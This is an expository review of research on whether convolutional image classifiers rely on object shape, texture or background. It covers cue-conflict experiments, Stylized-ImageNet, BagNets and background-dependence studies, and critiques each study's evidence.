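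In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues adapted the test for Inception, another CNN trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three pictures, for example a silver tuning fork (the probe), a black tuning fork (the shape match) and a silver guitar capo (the colour match). They ran all three through the network and recorded the values in the last layer before the class probabilities. They gave the probe the label of the match whose values were closer to the probe's. The shape bias was the share of probes that received the shape match's label, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

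Inception's shape bias was 0.68 on 50 triples of pictures from a psychology laboratory and 0.97 on 30 triples that the team collected from the web. The first figure is less reliable than it would be with 50 independent triples, because the set has only ten groups of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds. The team also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. Their shape bias on the laboratory pictures averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049, although their test accuracies were almost identical. Test accuracy therefore could not have been used to choose the copy with the strongest shape bias.

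The children's test set shape against size and texture, but Ritter and colleagues set shape only against colour. A network that favours shape over colour can still favour texture over shape. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) included texture in a test closer to the children's and still found a preference for shape.

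*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) cast doubt even on the preference for shape over colour. The team used negative images, which replace each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. This turns light areas dark but leaves the contours in place. They trained a small CNN in three ways on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

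| Training images | MNIST: ordinary | MNIST: negative | CIFAR10: ordinary | CIFAR10: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Also negatives, with correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Also negatives, with labels shifted by one class | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

With shifted labels, a negative image of a "2" is labeled "3" during training, so the network has to use brightness as well as shape. This network still did as well as the others on ordinary digits. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no built-in shape bias and do not need one for high test accuracy.

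But CNNs could learn to ignore the reversal. After training on negatives of nine digits, the network classified 97.7% of negatives of the tenth correctly. Without batch normalisation, a standard step that keeps a network's internal values on a steady scale during training, it classified none correctly.

A low score on negative images is weak evidence against the use of shape. Reversing the brightness also reverses every edge, and a filter that responds to a dark-to-light edge gives no positive response to a light-to-dark one. A network that relied entirely on contours could therefore misclassify them. The findings of Ritter and colleagues and of Hosseini and colleagues are compatible, because a network may match a black tuning fork with a silver one and still misread a digit in negative.

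### Texture statistics and the Gram matrix

The case for texture began with a method for generating it. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by how strongly the filters of VGG-19 respond together. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of responses, one for each position in the image. For filters i and j, the researchers multiply the two responses at each position k and add up the products:

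G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

The table of these sums for all pairs of filters is called the Gram matrix. It records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. Suppose one filter responds to woolly curls and another to dark patches. At three positions, the first filter's responses are 2, 0, 1 and the second's are 1, 0, 3, so their entry in the matrix is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 5. Shuffling the positions while keeping each pair of responses together does not change the entry. If the dark patches shift so that the second filter's responses become 0, 1, 3, the entry falls to 3 because the curls and dark patches coincide less.

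To generate a texture, the researchers start with random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices in several layers match those of an original image. If the original shows an object, the result is a texturised image, with recognisable fragments in the wrong arrangement. Matching later layers, whose units have wider receptive fields, produces larger fragments. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses essentially this procedure.

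Gatys and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from Gram matrices alone. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.7%, against 88.6% for the complete VGG-19. The small gap does not show that arrangement hardly matters, because a single unit in that layer could respond to the arrangement of a whole object before the Gram matrix discarded positions. Adding up VGG-19's filters and pooling steps gives each unit a receptive field of 268 pixels, and the images were only 224 pixels wide. The researchers also noticed that some filters respond only along the borders of the image, so the matrix retains a little information about position.

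Texturised images are a better test because they break up the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues cite the group's 2017 review of its work on texture synthesis, *Texture and art with deep neural networks*, as evidence that CNNs can still classify such images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) report that VGG-16, which is slightly shallower than VGG-19, scored 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on texturised ones. People found many of the texturised images much harder.

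So VGG-16 can recognise many objects without their global shape. But the procedure builds each image to reproduce the responses inside a network of this kind, so it would be surprising if the label usually changed. Brendel and Bethge mention that the procedure does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, two deeper families of CNN, so the result may not apply to them.

### Sketches and glass figurines

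Other researchers removed the texture and kept the shape. Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, tested two networks trained on ImageNet with 80 line drawings for each of nine classes, including aeroplanes, horses and trucks. People recognise about 73% of the drawings in the collection these came from. AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012, ranked "safety pin" among its ten most probable labels for 79 of the 80 aeroplanes. GoogLeNet ranked "hook" among its top ten for all 80. For the horse drawings, the correct label ranked on average 724th out of 1,000 with AlexNet and 780th with GoogLeNet, both below the middle of the list.

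Birds did best, with average ranks of 27 and 42 in the two networks, and the study suggests that the larger number of bird photographs in ImageNet helped. Another possible explanation is that the researchers merged 60 ImageNet labels into "bird". If they counted the highest-ranked of the 60, a random ordering would give an average rank of about 16, better than either network's.

The sketches differ from photographs in more than texture, since they are mostly white paper with a few thin lines. The networks' answers suggest that they treated the lines as thin objects. Ballester and Araujo point to another CNN that scored 74.9% after training on sketches, with stroke order as an additional input, so the failure probably comes from training on photographs rather than from the design of CNNs.

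Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran a more systematic series of tests in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The table shows how often the correct label was among the five that VGG-19 rated most probable.

| Images | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 by shape, 7 of 40 by texture |
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
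| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 |
| Silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 5 of 6 |
| Silhouettes with sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up by the same group, says that the networks classified such images by texture. The original counts are less clear. The most probable label matched the shape in 5 images, the texture in 4 and neither in the other 31. Of the two relevant labels alone, the texture label was more probable in 23 images and the shape label in 17.

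Shape beat texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, a large difference that the average doesn't show. Baker and colleagues suggest that texture is less useful for identifying manufactured objects, since a sofa can have almost any upholstery but a leopard's fur varies little. An animal's outline also changes when it moves.

The glass figurines kept an object's three-dimensional form but not its usual surface. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask". Its labels for a grand piano and a shark included the right one, but it failed on all five of the other glass pianos the researchers tried. It did just as badly on outline drawings, and "envelope" was among its top five labels for 19 of the 40.

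Black silhouettes were much easier, and the score of 20 out of 40 is broadly in line with the result of Kubilius and colleagues. The colour of the silhouettes affected accuracy, although it carries no information about shape. VGG-19 got only 9 of the same 40 silhouettes right when they were red and 7 when they were white on black.

The researchers then tested which aspect of shape the network used. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. People named 23% of the rearranged objects after seeing each picture for one second, and 37% with unlimited viewing time. The team next restored the arrangement and gave the contours jagged edges. VGG-19 failed on all six, while people named 92% after one second. Baker and colleagues concluded that the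 networks have access to local shape but not to global shape.

The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. VGG-19 clearly used contours, since the black silhouettes contain nothing else that distinguishes one object from another. But the comparison of local and global shape depends on six pictures and one network. Moving the parts reduced the probability of the correct label by an average factor of 2.26. This drop could reflect some sensitivity to arrangement, or just damage to local contours where the researchers cut the shapes. The sawtooth edges also added a false cue. The network's answers included poodles and terriers, perhaps because the jagged contour resembled curly fur. A network with some access to global shape could still fail if that cue were strong enough.

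### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge left the images unchanged and built a network that cannot use the arrangement of parts, then measured how well it could classify them. To make their BagNets, they took ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the values at a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. The three versions have receptive fields at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide.

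A BagNet processes each small patch of a picture separately. It converts the patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network then averages the scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities. If four patches score 6, 2, 0 and −4 for "sheep", the average is 1, wherever in the picture the patches lie. Brendel and Bethge's example is that five loose wheels would provide more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle does.

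The averaging resembles that of the Fisher vector classifier, but a BagNet learns how to describe each patch and has no separate regions to encode rough position. Geirhos and colleagues report the following top-5 accuracies on ImageNet.

| Network | Largest patch | Share of a 224-by-224 image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 100% | 92.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
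| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |

Brendel and Bethge give slightly higher figures for the two larger patch sizes, 87.6% and 80.5%. The lower figure is about the same as AlexNet's. Earlier classifiers that counted local patterns had reached 75% at most.

Local patches therefore contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs, at least by the lenient top-5 measure. But an ordinary CNN may not use only local patches. ResNet-50 can combine distant parts of an image, so it might recognise a sheep by its outline even when a few tufts of wool would be enough.

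A patch can contain local shape and context as well as texture. Much of the evidence in the BagNets' heatmaps lay around the contours of objects, and local shapes such as eyes and legs were important for animals. The BagNets also used context. They recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera. The success of BagNets shows that networks can classify ImageNet images well without global shape, but not how much of that accuracy depends on texture.

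Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary CNNs behave like BagNets. A BagNet adds up votes from separate patches. If hiding one patch lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and hiding another, far from the first, lowers it by 3, hiding both must lower it by 5. If a network's score also depends on whether two wheels belong to one frame, the combined drop could be larger or smaller. The researchers covered about a quarter of each image with separate grey squares and compared the combined drop with the sum of the individual drops. VGG-16 behaved almost like a BagNet when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the combined drop differed more from the sum.

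A masking test gave similar results. The team divided each image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and hid the 100 squares, about an eighth of the image, that BagNet-33 scored as most important. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.19 in VGG-16, but only to 0.39 in ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The ordinary networks evidently used many of the same patches as the BagNets, and the deeper one could use more of the remaining image.

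Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part". That qualification matters most for the deeper networks. ResNet-50 scores 6.5 points higher than BagNet-33, so using image regions more than 33 pixels wide helps on ImageNet. The extra accuracy could come from global shape, larger pieces of texture, or the relation between an object and its background. BagNets do far worse on stylised images, in which a painting's style replaces the local texture, but ordinary CNNs trained on such images can learn to classify them.

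## 2018 to 2019: images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

When a network mislabels a silhouette or sketch, it may not be using shape, or the picture may just be too unlike the photographs it learned from. Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a study posted in November 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They used images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. People nearly always named the shape, while four CNNs named the texture more often. The team then trained a network on photographs repainted in random styles, and that network mostly named the shape.

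### One procedure for people and networks

The study used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six other objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard). The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. These networks choose among 1,000 labels, so the researchers mapped the labels to the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example.

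Each trial for the human participants lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to show them where to look, and the image followed for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern, called a mask, then covered the same area for 200 milliseconds, after which participants had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons in a 4 by 4 grid. The mask was meant to make the comparison fairer by leaving little time for feedback, in which later stages of the human visual system send signals back to earlier ones. These CNNs cannot do this.

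Participants first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer. In the experiments, the researchers gave neutral instructions. They asked people to click the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them, "There is no right or wrong answer". In total, 97 people completed 48,560 trials in nine experiments, and nobody took part in more than one. Ten people did the main test with conflicting cues, which had 1,280 images and took 47 minutes.

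### Images with a single cue

The researchers began with 160 colour photographs, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background to remove nearly all context. They made a grey version, a black silhouette and an edge-detector line drawing of each photograph. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they were often crowds of the same object, such as many bottles. Geirhos and colleagues report the following accuracies, where guessing would give about 6%.

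| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Grey photographs | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Silhouettes | 44% | 49% | 48% | 54% | 75% |
| Edge drawings | 40% | 28% | 24% | 18% | 87% |
| Textures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores on colour photographs and textures are uninformative about the networks, because the team replaced any image that one of the four got wrong. People did better on edge drawings than on silhouettes, presumably because the drawings also show the contours inside the object, but all four networks did worse. ResNet-50 was the best network on silhouettes and the worst on edge drawings, so these scores cannot simply measure how well each network uses shape.

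Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to CNNs coping badly with large changes in image statistics. They therefore needed images that combined the shape of one object with the usual amount of surface detail, taken from another.

### Style transfer

They used a tool from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), which extended the trio's texture synthesis to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. The software again uses VGG-19 to adjust random noise, but the new image now has to match both the painting and the photograph. Its Gram matrices in five layers should match those of the painting, which gives it the painting's colours and brushwork. Its responses in one fairly late layer should match those of the photograph at every position, which keeps the objects where they are.

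The mismatch with the photograph is the content loss:

L_content = ½ Σ (F_ij − P_ij)²

Here P_ij is the response of filter i at position j to the photograph, and F_ij is the response to the new image. Suppose a filter responds to pointed ears, and its responses to the photograph at three positions are 4, 0 and 1. If its responses to the new image are 0, 4 and 1, the ear has moved, and the content loss is ½ × (16 + 16 + 0) = 16. The filter's own entry in the Gram matrix is the sum of its squared responses, which is 17 for both images. Moving the ear therefore raises the content loss but does not change that entry.

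The total loss adds the two parts together:

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

A larger α preserves more of the photograph, and a larger β brings in more of the painting. Gatys and colleagues note that usually no image perfectly matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style, so the result is a compromise.

Geirhos and colleagues used the version of the method published in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), with a texture picture in place of the painting. The 160 objects and 48 textures allowed 7,680 combinations, too many for one session with a human participant, so the team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The team excluded those from the analysis, leaving 1,200 images in which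 shape and texture conflicted.

The study's best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. The table gives ResNet-50's three most probable labels for the skin alone, the original photograph of the cat and the combination.

| Image | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin | Indian elephant, 81.4% | Indri, 10.3% | Black swan, 8.2% |
| Cat | Tabby cat, 71.1% | Grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
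| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | Indri, 26.4% | Black swan, 9.6% |

The combined image received the same three labels as the skin alone, in the same order. Together they account for 99.9% of the probability, which leaves about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including every kind of cat. Adding the cat's outline increased the probability of the indri, a large lemur.

### The shape bias score

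This example is more extreme than the average. To summarise all 1,200 images, the team counted the answers that matched the shape (S) and those that matched the texture (T), and calculated:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

A score of 100% means that every answer matching either cue matched the shape, and 50% means no preference.

| Tested on conflicting images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
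| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks preferred texture, though AlexNet only slightly. AlexNet's score depends on the version tested. Geirhos's team later tested versions from a different software library, according to the supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2019 follow-up study. In those tests, AlexNet scored 25.3% and VGG-16 9.2%, while ResNet-50 stayed at 22.1%.

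The formula leaves out the many images for which the answer matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. In the follow-up, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) give exact figures for networks they trained themselves. Their ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. It named neither on the remaining 39.9%. VGG-16 named neither on 32.3% of the images. AlexNet named neither on 41.8% and the texture on another 41.8%.

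The Register (2019) mistook people's shape bias of 95.9% for the share of shapes they recognised, reporting that the 97 participants were accurate 95.9% of the time. It also had the wrong number of people, since only ten took this test.

The score also cannot separate a preference for texture from difficulty with shape. The researchers had checked that all four networks recognised every texture by itself, but not every shape, because the original photographs also contained the object's own texture. The networks classified only about half of the silhouettes correctly. Some of the texture answers may therefore have come from images whose shape the network could not have recognised even without a competing texture.

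### Checks with people and with other images

People may have had difficulty ignoring shape. In two further experiments, the team showed the same 1,280 images to new participants. Ten people who were asked to ignore the textures answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten were asked to ignore the shapes and click the category that matched the texture, but they still mostly clicked the one that matched the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the published data that this second group identified the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

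Yet people had recognised 90% of the textures when they saw them alone. The shape may be hard to ignore, style transfer may make textures harder for people to recognise in a fifth of a second, or both. The human score of 95.9% therefore probably reflects difficulty with these textures as well as a preference for shape.

The textures may be easier for the networks to recognize than the shapes. Hermann and colleagues point out that the test images were not made independently of the kind of model being tested, because style transfer copies the image statistics that VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, responds to. Of the four networks, VGG-16 is the most similar to VGG-19 and had the strongest preference for texture, but with only four networks this could easily be a coincidence.

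Geirhos and colleagues therefore also made conflicting images without style transfer, by cutting textures to the outline of an object and leaving the background white. The 32 people who saw these filled silhouettes still preferred shape. The networks' bias towards texture was weaker than with the style-transfer images, which agrees with Baker and colleagues' mixed results with VGG-19 on similar images.

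The researchers put less weight on this experiment because shape and texture are harder to tell apart in filled silhouettes. Style transfer also covers the background with the new texture, whereas a filled silhouette confines the texture to the object. How strongly a network seems to prefer texture depends at least partly on how the researchers make the conflicting images, and this problem was central to the later dispute over the test.

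Other CNNs of the time generally had a preference in the same direction. The team found it in the much deeper ResNet-152, in DenseNet-121 and in SqueezeNet, a very small network. It also appeared in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs.

### Stylized-ImageNet

If networks use texture because it is sufficient for ImageNet, training them on a dataset where texture is useless should make them learn other cues. The team built such a dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer helps to predict the label, while the larger contours mostly survive.

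Gradient descent from noise would have taken far too long for more than a million images. The team instead used adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) and which is nearly a thousand times faster. One network converts the photograph and the painting into filter responses. For each filter, the software then gives the photograph's responses the mean and spread of the painting's:

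x′ = s_p × (x − m_c) / s_c + m_p

Here x is a response to the photograph, m_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's responses, and m_p and s_p are the mean and standard deviation of the painting's responses. A second network turns the new responses back into an image. Suppose a filter responds with 2 and 6 at two positions in the photograph, which gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the painting's responses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the new values are 9 and 11. The second position still has the higher response, so the layout of the photograph is preserved.

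The second reason for choosing AdaIN was that the conflict images were made with the older method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on them just by learning AdaIN's quirks.

The team trained BagNets, which classify small image patches separately, on the new dataset to check that local patterns were no longer enough to classify the images. The table gives top-5 accuracy for each combination of training and test images.

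| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised | Trained and tested on stylised | Trained on stylised, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on stylised ones, even after training on stylised images. In a stylised image, a patch this small contains little besides brushwork. ResNet-50, which can combine information from the entire image, lost only about 14 points. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the dataset forces a network to integrate information over long distances. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on stylised images,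 when guessing would give 0.5%. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels must therefore contain useful information, much of it probably local shape, such as an eye or the edge of a wheel.

ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs reached just 16.4% accuracy on stylised ones. Training on stylised images gave 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which the researchers took as a sign that what a network learns from shape carries over well. But every network in the stylised experiments started from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

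Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, nearly as high as people's in many categories. The shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16 also rose. ResNet-50 also named the shape of filled silhouettes more often. This supports the result because silhouettes involve no style transfer, so the improvement cannot come from familiarity with stylised pictures.

The experiment showed that a standard CNN can learn to favour shape without any change to its design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data. They compared it to Occam's razor, because a network does not need to learn much else if textures are sufficient.

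### Accuracy and object detection

The researchers next tested whether the change was useful by comparing four ways of training ResNet-50: on ordinary ImageNet, on stylised images only, on both together, and on both together followed by further training on ordinary ImageNet. They named the network from the fourth method Shape-ResNet.

They measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then used each network as the starting point for an object detector, which has to draw a rectangle around every object and label it. They tested detection on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, and scored it by mean average precision, counting a rectangle as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. The last column gives the error on ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs, scaled so that AlexNet's error is 100. Lower is better.

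| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 | PASCAL VOC detection | MS COCO detection | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7% | 52.3% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6% | 51.9% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0% | 53.8% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72% | 75.1% | 55.2% | 73.8 |

Training only on stylised images lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 16 points. Texture is a useful cue in such photographs, so a network that has learned to ignore it loses information. Shape-ResNet was 0.59 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but this gain is hard to interpret because Shape-ResNet also had much more training. The study did not compare it with a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs.

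The gain in detection was larger, from 70.7% to 75.1% on PASCAL VOC. Geirhos and colleagues found this plausible because the rectangle a detector has to draw follows the object's overall shape. But shape bias cannot be the whole reason, because the network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% and detected objects no better than the ordinary one. The paper does not give the shape bias of Shape-ResNet, so its higher scores cannot be attributed to a stronger preference for shape. The deeper ResNet-152 showed a similar pattern with smaller gains. Its detection score on PASCAL VOC rose from 76.9% to 78.3%, while training on stylised images alone lowered the score by almost two points.

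### Distorted images

Geirhos's interest in texture started with image noise. He explained in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that a little noise quickly disturbs an image's local structure but leaves the object's shape mostly intact. A network that uses shape should therefore classify noisy images more accurately than one that uses texture.

The team tested this with eight kinds of distortion at increasing strengths, including random noise, reduced contrast, filters that remove either coarse or fine detail, and several methods of scrambling an image locally. ResNet-50 trained on stylised images did better than the ordinary network on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy, although its training images included none of these distortions. In earlier work by the same group, a network trained on one kind of distortion became very good at classifying images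 with that kind but no better with others.

Blur, which removes fine detail, was the exception, and the network trained on stylised images did worse on it than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which blur destroys. If so, a preference for shape does not protect a network against blur when it needs sharp edges to recognise the shape.

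The results for training on stylised images alone are less favourable on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. The network did better than the ordinary one on ten of them, including all three types of noise. But it did much worse on some of the others, such as changes in brightness and most types of blur, and its average error was slightly higher, at 77.3 against 76.7.

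Training on both kinds of image worked best. It lowered the error to 69.3 and helped with all 15 kinds of damage except zoom blur and brightness. Shape-ResNet, with its extra training on ordinary photographs, lost more than half of this improvement. The most robust of the four networks was thus neither the most accurate on clean photographs nor the one that the team had shown to prefer shape. Variety in the training images could explain the benefit of mixing at least as well as shape bias, and later studies tested the two explanations separately.

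### What readers concluded

The study became the standard reference for the claim that CNNs prefer texture, and it persuaded some researchers who had expected otherwise. Geirhos and colleagues had quoted the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte as a proponent of the shape hypothesis, from a 2015 review in which he wrote that networks learn about the shapes typical of each category. After the study, Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that the work was changing researchers' understanding of how these networks recognise things. He was surprised that CNNs can combine local features into larger shapes but do not automatically do so when trained on standard images. He also said that texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale, which makes the contrast between the two less sharp than it appeared in headlines.

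Researchers agreed less about the cause. Felix Wichmann, one of the study's senior authors, saw the finding as a reminder of how strongly data shape what a network learns. In a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam (2026) still holds that purely feed-forward CNNs are fundamentally texture-biased, but attributes the bias to their architecture and does not expect more data to fix it.

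Many readers also concluded from the study that relying more on shape makes a network more robust. Its title states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, and Geirhos told Quanta Magazine, "The shape-based network got more robust for free". Others began to build on the idea. Sanja Fidler, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that her group's network became better at naming objects when it was also trained to mark their outlines. But Quanta Magazine reported that enough noise, or small changes to well-chosen pixels, could still cause Geirhos's shape-based networks to fail.

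## 2016 to 2026: how much classifiers depend on the background

Geirhos and colleagues placed their objects on white backgrounds, so their comparison of shape and texture excluded context. Ordinary photographs contain a lot of context, and the 2016 heatmaps had already shown that one classifier used water to recognise boats and a copyright tag to recognise horses. Researchers have since tested classifiers on objects in unusual surroundings, with widely varying results. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lost 6 points of accuracy when objects had backgrounds from random classes instead of matching ones. Another ResNet-50, trained on birds that nearly always had a matching background, scored 97% on average but only 60% on its worst combination of bird and background. Several of these tests changed other things along with the background, so not all of the lost accuracy is due to context.

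### A wolf classifier that detected snow

In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice it was bad if they saw explanations of its answers. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on the outputs of Inception's first pooling layer for those photographs. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

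The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, including two mistakes: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that alters parts of an image, records how the classifier's score changes and marks the parts that affected the score most. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so part of the change could come from looking at the pictures a second time.

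The experiment provides no evidence of how often classifiers rely on snow. Snow perfectly separated the two classes in the 20 training photographs, and the classifier used features from the first pooling layer of a CNN, which responds only to small, simple patterns, so it had little else to use.

### Camera traps at new locations

Camera traps provide a more natural test. These are fixed cameras, triggered by heat or motion, that biologists use to monitor wildlife. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a version of Inception on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new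 locations. The table gives the share of pictures that the model got wrong.

| Test images | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. More pictures from the same locations would not have solved the problem, since using four times as many per location raised accuracy at new locations by less than 3 percentage points.

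Cropping removed most of the background and about halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at locations seen in training. Some of the remaining gap may come from the strip of background left inside each crop. The locations also differed in lighting and equipment, as some cameras used infrared and others a white flash. The experiment shows that the classifier generalised poorly to new places, but not how much the background contributed.

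Object detectors did better, with mean average precision falling from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used the detectors' most confident result from a short sequence of frames, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point.

### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to break the usual links between objects and their surroundings. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects at home. Instructions on each worker's phone specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 orientations for the object and one of three camera angles, all chosen at random. After manual checks, the team kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

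Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on these 113 classes than on the same classes in ImageNet. People recognised about 95% of the objects. But a chair lying on its side in a bathroom has both an unusual orientation and an unusual background, so the total drop does not measure the effect of the background alone.

Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of room, camera angle and orientation with ResNet-152. Its accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between orientations. However, they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. With about 160 photographs per class, or 40 per room, chance alone would make the best of four equally hard rooms look more than 10 points better than the worst.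 The 15-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the room mattered.

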